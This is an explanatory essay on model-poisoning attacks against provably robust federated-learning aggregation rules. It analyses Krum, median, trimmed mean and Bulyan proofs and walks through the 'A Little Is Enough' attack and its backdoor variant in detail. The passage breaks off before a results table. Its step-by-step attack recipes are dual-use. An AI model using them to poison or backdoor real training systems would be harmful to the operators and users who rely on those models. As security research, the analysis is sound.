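# Attacks on provably robust federated aggregation rules, and how much weight a security argument can put on those rules

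## Federated learning, poisoning and the security claim at issue

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties. Each party (a client) keeps its data, uses them to compute a change to the shared model (an update), and sends the update to a central server, which combines the updates. Researchers at Google introduced the term in 2016 with phones in mind. For example, a keyboard app can learn to predict the next word from what millions of people type while their messages stay on their phones. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) list later uses in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. Google has trained models this way for next-word prediction, emoji suggestion and smart replies on Android, and Apple has done so for Siri and its QuickType keyboard. Groups of hospitals have built joint models on medical records, and groups of banks on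 financial data.

The server receives updates but not the data behind them, so it cannot directly tell whether a client trained honestly or made the numbers up. A client that makes them up to damage or steer the model is poisoning it. In 2017 researchers began to propose rules for combining updates, with mathematical proofs that the rules are robust against a minority of such clients. Within two years other researchers had published attacks that succeeded against these rules despite the proofs.

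### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey by several dozen researchers, break a typical round into five steps:

1. The server selects some of the available clients. Phones may qualify only while they are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current parameters of the shared model (the numbers that training adjusts) and a training program.
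3. Each client runs the program on its own data. Usually this means some steps of stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the model's error on a small random sample.
4. The clients send back their updates, and the server combines them into one.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round starts.

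An update can be a gradient (the direction and steepness of the error at the current parameters) or the change in parameters after local training. In the gradient version the whole round fits in one line:

x(t+1) = x(t) − γ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

Here x(t) is the shared model's parameters in round t, V₁ to Vₙ are the updates from the n clients, γ is the step size, and F is the aggregation rule, the function that turns n updates into one. By default F is the plain average. The server can replace F without changing the rest of the training loop, which is why so much security research has focused on F.

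Federated systems differ enormously in size. Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-device learning, where the clients are phones or other small devices, from cross-silo learning, where the clients are typically 2 to 100 organisations. A cross-device application draws on a population of a million to ten billion devices, selects 50 to 5,000 of them per round and runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds. Daly and colleagues report that one of Google's Japanese keyboard models used 6,500 devices per round, somewhat above that range. It trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, and 8.5 million different devices contributed.

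That was Google's older system. In the newer one, which Google now uses for models in its Gboard keyboard, phones upload encrypted training data once, and servers compute the gradients inside trusted execution environments (hardware that isolates running code and lets outsiders verify which code it is). A malicious phone could presumably still upload bad data, but it could no longer send an arbitrary update. The theorems and most of the attacks concern the classic round, in which phones can send arbitrary updates.

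### Why a plain average gives one client unlimited influence

Suppose ten clients train a model with a single parameter. Nine are honest, and each sends the update 1. If the tenth also sends 1, the average is 1, but if it sends −91, the average is (9 − 91) / 10 = −8.2. The model then moves in the wrong direction, and more than eight times as far as the honest clients would have moved it.

There is nothing special about −91. An attacker who wants the average to come out at some value U sends 10U − 9, so a target of −1 takes an update of −19 and a target of 1,000 takes 9,991. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general version, for any number of parameters and for any weighted sum in which every client has a non-zero weight. For the plain average, the malicious client sends

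Vₙ = n·U − (V₁ + … + Vₙ₋₁)

and the honest updates cancel out, leaving exactly U. Adding more honest clients doesn't help, since the attacker only has to send a larger number. To hit U exactly the attacker must know the sum of the honest updates, but a rough guess does nearly as well. With ten clients, an error of 2 in the guess shifts the result by only 0.2.

The median of the same ten numbers is 1, whatever the tenth client sends. Robust aggregation rules follow the same intuition and limit the influence of outlying updates. The best known are Krum, the coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean and Bulyan.

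But the example makes the median look better than it is, because the nine honest clients agree exactly. Suppose they send −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 instead. Their average and median are both still 1. If a tenth client sends −91, the median falls to 0.5, and no other value would lower it further. Sending −2 would have the same effect, and an honest client also sent −2, so no filter that uses only the numbers could single out the attacker. The attacker's influence is limited, and the limit depends on how much the honest updates differ from one another, a spread called the honest variance.

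Part of the honest variance is chance, since each client trains on a limited sample. The rest depends on how the data are distributed across clients. Data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) across clients if every client's examples are independent draws from the same distribution, as when someone shuffles one large dataset and divides it among them. Otherwise the data are heterogeneous. For example, Avent and colleagues note that pictures of kangaroos come from Australia or from zoos, and that some emoji are popular with one demographic but not with others. They write that the i.i.d. assumption "almost never holds in practice" in federated learning, though it greatly simplifies the mathematics. Blanchard and colleagues assumed i.i.d. data in their robustness proof.

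### Who the attacker is and what the attacker wants

The standard attackers in this literature are Byzantine clients, a term from distributed computing for components that may fail in any way. In Blanchard and colleagues' model, these clients know the aggregation rule and every honest update, work together, and may send any vector. Few real attackers know that much. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, concede that full knowledge has limited applicability in federated learning and use it to estimate an upper bound on the threat. Assuming such strong attackers is useful in a proof because a guarantee against Byzantine clients also covers weaker threats, such as crashed devices or an attacker who can tamper with a client's training data (data poisoning) but not with the update itself.

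The proofs do restrict the number of Byzantine clients, usually to less than half and for some rules to less than that. The attacker fraction can mean the attacker's share of the clients in one round or of the whole population, and these can differ. Suppose an attacker controls 20% of a large population and the server draws ten clients at random each round. On average two of the ten are malicious, but in about 3.3% of rounds five or more are, or about 33 rounds in a run of 1,000. With 50 clients per round, the same attacker would control at least half of them less than once in 50,000 rounds. Whether a theorem's condition holds in every round therefore depends on the number of clients per round as well as the attacker's share of the population.

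Attackers also differ in their goals. In untargeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to perform badly on inputs in general. Fang and colleagues describe this as a route to denial of service and suggest that a company might attack a competitor's system this way. An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to give a chosen output on chosen inputs and behave normally on everything else. In one example that Avent and colleagues discuss, the poisoned model labels green cars as birds and handles other pictures correctly.

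An operator would notice a wrecked model more easily than a backdoored one. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) regard wrecking a model as "not very interesting" for an attacker, since the server sees accuracy fall and can start excluding groups of clients to find the culprits. This seems a little too dismissive, because a slow or modest loss of accuracy could pass for an ordinary training problem. A backdoored model, however, can pass an accuracy test because the test set is unlikely to contain the attacker's inputs. An argument that a model is safe from poisoning therefore has to address both wrecking and backdoors, and a good accuracy figure is evidence only about wrecking.

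### The parts of an assurance argument

Engineers who must show that an aircraft or a medical device is acceptably safe often write an assurance case, a structured argument that regulators can inspect. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes this argument as a tree. The top of the tree is a claim, a statement about the system that is either true or false, and the bottom is evidence, such as test results, measurements or proofs. Inference steps connect the two, each leading from evidence or smaller claims to a larger claim. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt any of these parts.

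*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a drone's battery holds enough charge to complete the flight, with the defeater "Unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated." If the evidence for the claim is the monitor's reading, this defeater undermines the evidence. A record of the same drone running flat on the same route would be a reason to think the claim itself false. A strong headwind would break the inference from the reading to the claim, because the charge could be too small even if the reading were accurate. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) gives the usual names, calling a defeater undermining if it targets evidence, rebutting if it targets a claim and undercutting if it targets an inference step.

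Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish deductive steps, in which the premises guarantee the conclusion, from inductive steps, in which the premises support the conclusion but it could still be false. They want steps to be deductive wherever possible, which often means adding a side claim that makes an unstated assumption explicit (in the drone's case, that the wind will stay below some speed). The side claim then needs evidence.

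### The inference that the attacks put to the test

A developer who relies on a robust aggregation rule might argue as follows:

> The server uses a provably robust aggregation rule. Fewer clients are malicious than the rule tolerates. Therefore the trained model is safe from poisoning.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises alone. The first premise rests on a theorem that typically limits how far the combined update can deviate from the average of the honest clients' updates, or shows that training converges. The conclusion is about how the finished model behaves on users' inputs after hundreds or thousands of rounds. To connect the two, the developer needs several further claims. The honest clients' data must satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The bound must be tight enough to matter for this model, and it must limit a quantity that affects the model's behaviour. The deviation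 that the bound still allows must not be enough to insert a backdoor.

Avent and colleagues already find the first premise doubtful, noting that the guarantees may depend on assumptions "that are often not met". Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, raise a more difficult objection for anyone who relies on the proofs. Without disputing the earlier theorems, they show attacks that succeed while the theorems' assumptions hold, and they deny that a bound on distance is enough for security. Fang and colleagues make a similar objection to bounds on error rates. Those bounds ignore constant factors, so an error a hundred times larger counts as the same rate, and a bound can still hold after an attack that ruins the model in practice. In assurance terms, these two objections are undercutting defeaters, meaning that both premises can be true and the conclusion false.

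### Attacks from the data centre

Several of the attacks cited against federated learning were developed for a different setting. Baruch and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both worked on distributed training with i.i.d. data, where many machines share the work of training one model. These machines usually belong to a single organisation's cluster, and each can read any part of a common dataset. Xie and colleagues demonstrated their attack on 25 machines, 11 or 12 of which turned malicious partway through training and had access to the true gradient. Work on defences also mixed the two settings. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) names Google's federated learning as an application of a robustness theorem that assumes each machine has an equal share of the samples. Fang and colleagues, by contrast, framed their attack as one on federated learning from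 the start.

This difference can help or hinder an attacker. I.i.d. data keep the honest updates close together and leave an attacker little room to hide, so an attack that works under those conditions is a strong result against the rule itself. Baruch and colleagues say that federated learning makes the attacker's job easier, because each client's private data come from a different distribution, which breaks the assumption the defences rely on. But their attacker estimates the mean and spread of the honest updates from the machines it controls, which works because all the data look alike. In federated learning, that estimate may be poor because the attacker would be sampling a handful of phones out of millions.

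A malicious machine in a cluster also takes part in every round, whereas a phone may take part once or never. An attacker needs five machines to control a fifth of a 25-machine cluster, but would have needed 1,300 phones at a time, largely different ones each round, to control a fifth of each round in Google's older keyboard system. Citing a data-centre attack as evidence about phones or hospitals therefore requires a further inference, which can be challenged separately.

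## What the aggregation rules prove

The proofs behind the best-known aggregation rules start from different premises and reach conclusions about different quantities. In this section, n is the number of clients in a round, f is the number of those clients that are malicious, and d is the number of model parameters.

### Four algorithms

The coordinate-wise median treats every parameter separately. The server sorts the n values that the clients sent for that parameter and takes the middle one. The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter, but it drops a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest.

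Krum compares whole updates. Blanchard and colleagues, who named it after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire, define it as follows:

1. For each update, compute the squared distance to every other update.
2. Add up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances. The sum is the update's score.
3. Return the update with the lowest score, unchanged.

The second step ignores the f + 1 most distant updates because two malicious clients could together defeat the rule if the score covered all distances. One would send an enormous vector that moves the average of all updates far away, and the other would send that average, which always has the lowest sum of squared distances.

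Suppose seven clients, one of them malicious, train a one-parameter model. The six honest clients send 0, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 12, which average 5. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest of the seven values and averages the rest, while Krum scores each value by its distances to its four nearest neighbours.

| Rule | Malicious client sends −100 | Malicious client sends 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −10 | 4.43 |
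| Median | 3 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Krum | 3 | 2 |

When the attacker submits −100, Krum returns 3, which scores 35, while the malicious value scores 42,249. When the attacker submits 1, Krum doesn't select it either, but 1 is close to 2 and lowers that value's score to 22, just below the 23 that 3 now scores, so Krum returns 2. The inconspicuous 1 therefore moves Krum's output further from the honest average than −100 does.

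*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced Bulyan, which combines the two approaches. Bulyan repeatedly runs a base rule, usually Krum, and moves the chosen update into a separate set until that set holds n − 2f updates. For each parameter, it then drops the 2f values furthest from the set's median and averages the rest.

The rules tolerate different numbers of malicious clients. If f of the n clients are malicious, the median and the trimmed mean need an honest majority, Krum needs 2f + 2 < n, and Bulyan needs f ≤ (n − 3)/4. With 100 clients, the limit is 49 for the median and the trimmed mean, 48 for Krum, and 24 for Bulyan. Baruch and colleagues explain that Bulyan's limit is the lowest because its base rule must still have more than 2f updates to choose from in its last run, and most of the updates it selects must be honest.

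### Krum's guarantee concerns direction

Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum has a property they call (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. Here α is an angle of less than 90 degrees, g is the true gradient (the one that unlimited data would give) and F is the rule's output. The property consists of two conditions:

1. ⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0. The expected output has a positive inner product with the true gradient, so a small enough step based on it should lower the error on average.
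2. For r = 2, 3 and 4, the expected r-th power of the output's length is at most a linear combination of products of the honest updates' own moments. This excludes rare but enormous outputs, which could derail training even if the average direction were right.

Krum has this property if three premises hold:

1. 2f + 2 < n.
2. The honest updates are independent draws from one distribution whose mean is g.
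3. η(n, f) · σ < ‖g‖, where σ is the standard deviation of a whole honest update (Blanchard and colleagues write it as √d times a standard deviation per parameter) and

η(n, f) = √( 2 · ( n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ) )

The angle then satisfies sin α = η · σ / ‖g‖.

The difficult case in the proof is when Krum picks a malicious update. That update must have scored no worse than any honest one. When Krum scores an honest update, it ignores the f + 1 others furthest away. At most f of those are malicious, so at least one is honest, and it is at least as far away as every neighbour that counts towards the score. The distances between honest updates therefore limit the honest scores, which in turn limit how far the chosen update can be from the true gradient.

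The third premise, on the variance-to-norm ratio, is demanding. With 100 clients and 10 malicious ones, η is about 20.8, so the standard deviation of an honest update must be less than 5% of the length of the true gradient. With 25 clients and 11 malicious ones, the limit is 1.7%. Clients can reduce the noise by averaging over more examples, since the standard deviation falls with the square root of their number. If the standard deviation for a single example equals the gradient's length, each of the 100 clients needs at least 431 examples per update. The premise also becomes harder to satisfy as training approaches a good model, because the gradient shrinks.

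Part of this strictness may come from the proof. With no malicious clients, η would still be 14.1 for 100 clients, and Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a smaller factor would work. A failed premise also doesn't necessarily mean a bad output. In the seven-client example, σ is about 3.9 and η about 4.2. Their product is more than three times the honest average of 5, so the theorem doesn't apply, yet Krum returned a number with the right sign both times.

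Blanchard and colleagues then add assumptions about the loss function (the measure of error that training lowers) and the step sizes, and conclude that training reaches a region where the loss is "almost flat", with a gradient no longer than η · σ. A model in that region may be good or poor. The theorem also doesn't give the number of rounds needed to get there.

### Bulyan limits each parameter

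*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* argues that convergence is not enough, because distance adds up over many parameters and an update can be close to the others overall while one parameter is far off. Suppose honest updates have a standard deviation of 1 in each of a million parameters. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about two million. A malicious client sends the honest average but adds 900 to one parameter. Its squared distance to an honest update is about 1.81 million, with one million from the honest noise and 810,000 from the change. Krum would therefore select this update over the honest ones, even though one parameter is off by 900 standard deviations.

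Bulyan's second stage prevents an attacker from putting the whole deviation into one parameter. Bulyan's theorem limits the deviation from honest updates to the order of σ/√d in each parameter, which is about the size of the honest noise there. But a deviation of σ/√d in all d parameters gives a total deviation of order σ, so an attacker can still make small changes to many parameters at once.

Bulyan takes the convergence part of its guarantee, and the premises behind it, from its base rule. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives the same variance-to-norm condition, with the same constant η, for Krum and for Bulyan on top of Krum. A developer who moves from Krum to Bulyan therefore gets a stronger conclusion but must still show that the honest updates meet that condition.

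### The median and the trimmed mean: how far the model ends up from the best one

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, bounded the distance between the trained parameters and the best possible ones. Let each client hold s data points. (Yin and colleagues write m for the number of clients and n for the data points per client.) Up to constants and logarithms, the error with the trimmed mean is of order

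f/(n√s) + 1/√(ns)

The first term is the error that malicious clients add, and the second is the ordinary sampling error from having ns data points in total. With 1,000 clients and 100 data points each, the second term is about 0.003. If 100 of the clients are malicious, the first term is 0.01, three times as large. More data per client would reduce the first term, but more clients wouldn't if a tenth of them were still malicious. Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can achieve a better rate in general. The median has the same rate plus a term of order 1/s, which matters when each client has little data.

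The result for the trimmed mean has these premises:

1. The data are i.i.d. across clients, and every client takes part in every round.
2. The loss is smooth and, averaged over the distribution of the data, strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl and has a single lowest point.
3. Extreme values in the gradients are exponentially rare (the gradients are sub-exponential).
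4. The trimmed share at each end is at least the attacker fraction and less than half.

The server therefore has to know an upper limit on the attacker fraction, and setting it too high loosens the bound. The median doesn't require this limit and allows gradients with heavier tails, as long as their variance and skewness are bounded. Neural networks violate the second premise, so Yin and colleagues proved a weaker result for them, that the model passes through a region where the gradient is small at some point during training.

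The median also comes with a condition that is easy to overlook. The theorem requires

f/n + √( d · log(…) / (n − f) ) + 0.47 · S/√s < 1/2

where S limits the skewness and the logarithm grows slowly with the amount of data and the size of the parameter space. The square root alone must stay below one half, so the clients must outnumber the parameters by more than four to one, even before counting the logarithm. A round of 6,500 phones, as in Google's older keyboard system, would cover a model with at most about 1,600 parameters.

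Yin and colleagues' own experiments went well beyond what the theorem covers. For the simpler of their two models, a logistic regression with 7,850 parameters, the condition would have required more clients than there were training images (60,000). In one experiment on images of handwritten digits, 5% of the clients trained on reversed labels (0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on). Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with the plain average but only to 87.2% with the median. The median still worked against this rather mild attack, but the evidence for that is the experiment, not the theorem.

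The error also depends on the number of parameters, d, which multiplies the rate above in the trimmed mean's bound. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that the favourable dependence on the attacker fraction requires the assumptions about skewness and tails. If the only assumption is that the updates' spread is limited in every direction, the error of both rules must grow with √d, which is 1,000 for a model with a million parameters. Other rules have bounds without that factor.

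### A bound with almost no premises

These guarantees are hard to compare, since one concerns direction, another single parameters and a third the final model. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed a common measure. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any set S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

where the sum runs over the vectors in S and x̄ is their average. If S is the set of honest clients, the squared distance between the output and the honest average is at most κ times the honest variance. The definition covers every possible S because the server doesn't know which clients are honest.

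This is a statement about any list of vectors. It doesn't require i.i.d. data, a convex loss or a long gradient, only an honest majority. Allouah and colleagues proved it for several rules, including a slightly adapted Krum that ignores the f most distant updates instead of f + 1. The last column gives κ for 100 clients with 10 malicious ones:

| Rule | Proven κ | n = 100, f = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Krum (adapted) | 6 · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 6.75 |
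| Median | 4 · (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 5.06 |
| Trimmed mean | 6 · f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 0.84 |
| Minimum for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.125 |

A small example shows where the minimum comes from. Suppose ten clients, two of them malicious, send eight zeros and two ones. If the zeros are the honest updates, their variance is 0, so a robust rule has to return exactly 0. If instead the ones are honest and two of the zeros are malicious, the honest average is 0.25. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so the rule still returns 0, and its squared error is a third of the honest variance. That fraction equals f/(n − 2f) for n = 10 and f = 2, and no robust rule can guarantee a smaller one.

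The trimmed mean comes fairly close to this minimum, and its κ approaches zero as the attacker fraction does, unlike the κ of Krum or the median. Suppose 50 honest clients send −1 and 50 send 1, so that their average is 0, and a single malicious client sends 1. The trimmed mean returns about 0.01, but the median and Krum both return 1, which is as far from the honest average as any honest client is. Under either of those two rules, an attacker with less than 1% of the clients can therefore decide the result when honest clients are split like this.

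This guarantee has fewer premises, but it can be too weak to rule out a step in the wrong direction. In the seven-client example, the honest variance is 15.3 and κ for the adapted Krum is 7.2, so the output may be up to 10.5 away from the honest average of 5. That allows anything from −5.5 to 15.5, a wider range than the honest updates cover, and any negative output is a step in the wrong direction. To exclude those outputs, the developer has to add another variance-to-norm condition, that κ times the honest variance is smaller than the squared length of the honest average.

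Allouah and colleagues also derived what κ means for training. They assume a smooth loss, clients that compute gradients on all their data in every round, and an honest variance that never exceeds G². After T rounds, the squared gradient of the honest clients' average loss is at most

4κG² + 4L · (initial loss − lowest possible loss)/T

where L measures how quickly the gradient can change. The second term vanishes with more rounds, but the first remains for as long as honest clients' data differ. Allouah and colleagues make it smaller by mixing the updates before aggregation, which lowers κ.

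### MultiKrum: popular first, proven later

Krum keeps only one update, which wastes most of the honest clients' work. MultiKrum averages the m updates with the lowest scores. In the seven-client example with m = 6 and the adapted scores, it drops the malicious client's −100 and returns exactly 5. If the malicious client sends 1 instead, MultiKrum drops the honest 12 and returns 3.17.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, cite eleven publications as signs that practitioners prefer MultiKrum to Krum, and write that no proof of MultiKrum's robustness existed before their paper. However, Blanchard and colleagues had sketched a proof in 2017 for a version that reruns Krum after removing each winner. They listed the simpler version, which computes the scores once, as an open problem, and Bareilles and colleagues analysed that version. For about nine years,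 anyone who cited the original theorem in support of the simpler version was relying on a proof about a different algorithm.

For m = n − f, the new upper bound on κ is

((n − f)/(n − 2f)) · ( √((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f) )²

With 100 clients and 10 malicious ones, this gives 2.6. Bareilles and colleagues also lowered the bound for Krum from 6.75 to 6.6 in the same setting. Their lower bounds place the smallest valid κ between 0.5 and 2.6 for MultiKrum and between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum. MultiKrum has the better guarantee, but because the ranges overlap, the proof doesn't settle which rule is more robust in the worst case. In this setting, MultiKrum's bound is better than Krum's only if m, the number of updates the server averages, is at least 39.

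### What the theorems do not cover

These conclusions limit the direction of an update, its distance from the honest average, the model's distance from the best parameters, or the gradient of an average loss. None of them limits the model's output on a particular input. An input that no honest client holds doesn't enter the honest clients' loss, so two models can have the same loss and give different outputs on it. An attacker who wants a backdoor can look for such inputs.

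The theorems don't supply the numbers for a given deployment either. Yin and colleagues' rates leave out constant factors. Allouah and colleagues state theirs, but to use them a developer needs G, the largest variance among honest updates that can occur at any point in training. The server can't measure G directly because it receives the honest updates mixed with malicious ones. A developer could estimate G from a trial with trusted clients, but would then have to argue that the real clients are no more diverse than the trusted ones.

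The theorems also apply to algorithms as defined on paper, and papers sometimes define the same rule differently. Bareilles and colleagues treat their definition of Krum as equivalent to the original, whereas Allouah and colleagues count the same neighbours but call their version an adaptation. The difference can change the result. For the seven numbers in which the malicious client sends 1, the original definition returns 2 and the adapted one returns 3. Baruch and colleagues' version of Bulyan selects n − 2f updates by repeatedly picking the best, while *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* describes a version that repeatedly discards the worst until n − 2f − 2 remain. A developer who cites a theorem about Krum or Bulyan therefore has to check which version it covers and whether the server's code implements that version.

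## Small coordinated changes hidden in the variance of honest updates

Robust aggregation rules discard or outvote updates that lie far from the others, but Baruch and colleagues showed that an attacker can damage the model without sending such updates. In their attack, all malicious clients shift every parameter slightly in the same direction, by an amount that honest clients often exceed by chance.

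### How the attacker chooses the shift

The attacker works from the malicious clients' own i.i.d. data, without seeing the honest updates:

1. Each of the f malicious clients first trains honestly on its own data.
2. For each parameter, the attacker computes the mean and the standard deviation σ of the f results. (In this section, σ refers to a single parameter.)
3. The attacker chooses a number z, and every malicious client sends mean + z·σ in every parameter.

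A larger z does more damage if the rule accepts the update, but it also makes the update easier to reject. Baruch and colleagues derive z from what it takes to control the median. The malicious clients are in the minority, so they need some honest clients to lie even further out than they do. The number they need is

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

With 50 clients, 24 of them malicious, s is 2. If two honest clients send values above the malicious one, the malicious value is the median. The attacker therefore wants the largest z that still leaves about two honest clients above the malicious value.

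The first version of the paper sets z to 1.75, the value that exceeds 48/50 = 96% of a normal distribution. But 24 of the 50 clients are malicious and don't follow that distribution. Of the 26 honest clients, only 4%, or about one, should lie beyond 1.75σ. Counting only the honest clients gives a fraction of 24/26 and a z of about 1.43. A reviewer of the version that Baruch and colleagues submitted to the NeurIPS conference wrote the fraction as (n − f − s)/(n − f), which is 24/26 here, so that version seems to have corrected the error.

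The slip makes little difference to the attack. The probability that at least two of the 26 honest clients lie beyond the malicious value is about 28% if z is 1.75 and 60% if z is 1.43. When fewer than two do, the median falls on or next to the highest of the remaining honest values, which is also far above the mean.

The derivation fits the experiments less well. Baruch and colleagues used 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, the most that Bulyan tolerates. The attacker then needs 14 honest clients whose values are further from the mean than the malicious value, so z should be about 0.36 (0.60 by the first version's formula). The accuracy experiments used z values of 1 and 1.5, which Baruch and colleagues justified with the 50-client example. In most of these runs, the malicious value can't have been the median of all the updates, so the damage needs another explanation.

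### Why the plain average did better than the robust rules

Baruch and colleagues trained two image classifiers, one with about 80,000 parameters on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and one with about a million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Without an attack, the MNIST classifier reached 96.1% accuracy and the CIFAR-10 classifier reached 59.6%. All the accuracy figures are the best reached during training, because the server tests the model after each round and keeps the best one.

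On CIFAR-10, Baruch and colleagues made 20% of the clients malicious and set z to 1. They report losses as percentages of the clean accuracy (if the 66% loss under Krum were in percentage points, it would exceed the clean accuracy). The second column below shows how far each rule's output should move, calculated for ten malicious clients out of 51 and normally distributed honest values.

| Rule | Calculated shift per parameter | Reported loss of accuracy | Accuracy left |
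|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.2σ | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5σ | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 0.8σ | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 1.0σ | 66% | 20% |

The plain average dilutes the attack, since if ten of 51 clients shift their updates by 1σ, the average moves by only about 0.2σ. The robust rules throw away some honest updates, and this attack influences which ones.

The trimmed mean in these experiments keeps the n − 2f values closest to the median. The malicious values pull the median up by about 0.3σ, which leaves them fairly close to it and the lowest honest values far away. The rule therefore keeps the ten malicious values and discards mostly low honest ones. The version that Yin and colleagues analysed removes equal numbers of values from both ends and should move by only about 0.3σ here. Baruch and colleagues say that their results are similar for all variants, but the 45% loss was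 not measured directly on the version with the theorem.

Krum fails because it scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to the 39 nearest others, then keeps only the update with the lowest score. The squared distance between two honest updates averages 2σ² per parameter. A malicious update that is exactly 1σ from the honest mean in every parameter is just as far from an honest update on average, with σ² from the honest client's noise and σ² from the shift. It also has nine identical copies at distance zero. Its score is therefore about 30 × 2 = 60, compared with about 39 × 2 = 78 for an honest update, both in units of σ² per parameter, so Krum picks the malicious update.

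A second experiment supports this explanation. Baruch and colleagues had all the clients shift their updates while the server used the plain average. With a shift of 1σ, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 20.9%, almost the same as under Krum with only a fifth of the clients malicious. Krum lost 33% of the clean accuracy when just 5% were malicious.

Bulyan has both weaknesses. Its first stage uses Krum to select 31 updates. These can include all ten malicious ones, which would raise the malicious share from 20% of the clients to 32% of the selection. The second stage averages only the 11 values closest to the median.

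The model trained on MNIST was harder to damage. When every client shifted its update by 1σ, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 82.4%. Baruch and colleagues explain that clients quickly agree on an easy task, which leaves the attacker less variance to hide in. The four rules still ranked in the same order on MNIST, with 12 malicious clients and z set to 1.5.

The attack may not have caused all of these losses. Baruch and colleagues compare every rule with a single clean run, apparently one that used the plain average, but a robust rule can reduce accuracy even if all clients are honest. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) reports a reduction of around 5% for a system that uses a different robust rule. The reduction could be larger for Krum, which uses only one client's update per round. Even so, it is unlikely to account for most of a 66% loss.

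The plain average is still a poor choice. As Baruch and colleagues point out, a single client can take complete control of it with one large update. They add that an attacker who doesn't know which rule the server uses could have one malicious client send a large update and the rest send small coordinated changes.

### Why a small shift does lasting damage

An honest update is often off by 1σ in some parameter, but training still works because these errors go in different directions and largely cancel out over many rounds. The attacker shifts the parameter in the same direction every time, so the shifts add up.

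Take a model with one parameter x and the loss μx²/2, where μ measures how steeply the loss curves. The best value is x = 0, and the true gradient is μx. Suppose the attack adds a constant bias to the combined update, so that the server receives μx − b instead. Then

x(t+1) = x(t) − γ · (μ·x(t) − b)

Subtracting b/μ from both sides gives

x(t+1) − b/μ = (1 − γμ) · (x(t) − b/μ)

If the step size γ is small, the distance to b/μ shrinks by the same factor every round. The model therefore comes to rest at b/μ instead of 0, with a loss of

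μ · (b/μ)² / 2 = b²/(2μ)

More rounds don't help, and neither do smaller steps, since the result doesn't depend on γ. For example, with μ = 0.1 and b = 0.5, x settles at 5 and the loss at 1.25.

The losses also add up across parameters. With μ = 1 and a bias of 0.001, a single parameter contributes 0.0000005, but a million such parameters contribute 0.5. For comparison, guessing at random among ten classes gives a loss of about 2.3 on the measure Baruch and colleagues used for training.

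The loss of a real neural network is more complicated than a simple bowl, and the bias changes during training because it is proportional to σ, which also changes. But the calculation still shows why limiting the error in each round doesn't by itself keep the damage to an acceptable level.

Defenses may also need to look at more than one round at a time. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) calls this the hardest attack from earlier work and argues that rules without a memory of past rounds can't stop it, because the malicious values are statistically indistinguishable from honest ones within a round. That holds for any single parameter but is less convincing for whole updates, since a server that checked for duplicates would easily notice ten identical million-entry vectors. However, the attacker could add a little noise to each copy, and the rules that Baruch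 and colleagues tested don't check for duplicates.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Baruch and colleagues objected that one defence, DRACO, makes no assumption about the attacker's updates. DRACO has several machines compute the same gradients, so the server can compare results that ought to match. This suits a data centre, but phones or hospitals that don't share their data can't repeat each other's calculations.

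### The backdoor variant

For a backdoor, the attacker uses the same range for a different purpose. Instead of pushing every parameter as far as possible, the malicious clients train a model that contains the backdoor and minimise

α · (error on the backdoor inputs) + (1 − α) · Σ ((new value − old value) / (z·σ))²

The sum runs over all parameters and penalises changes that are large compared with the honest variance. The attacker then moves any parameter still outside mean ± z·σ back to the edge of that range. Baruch and colleagues set both α and z to 0.2, so no parameter could be more than a fifth of a standard deviation from the estimated mean.

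In one version, the backdoor was a single training image that the model should assign to the wrong class. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time during training. In another, the attacker set a square of 5 × 5 pixels in the top left corner of an image to full brightness, and the model was supposed to assign any image with this square to class 0. With 12 of 51 clients malicious, the results were as follows:

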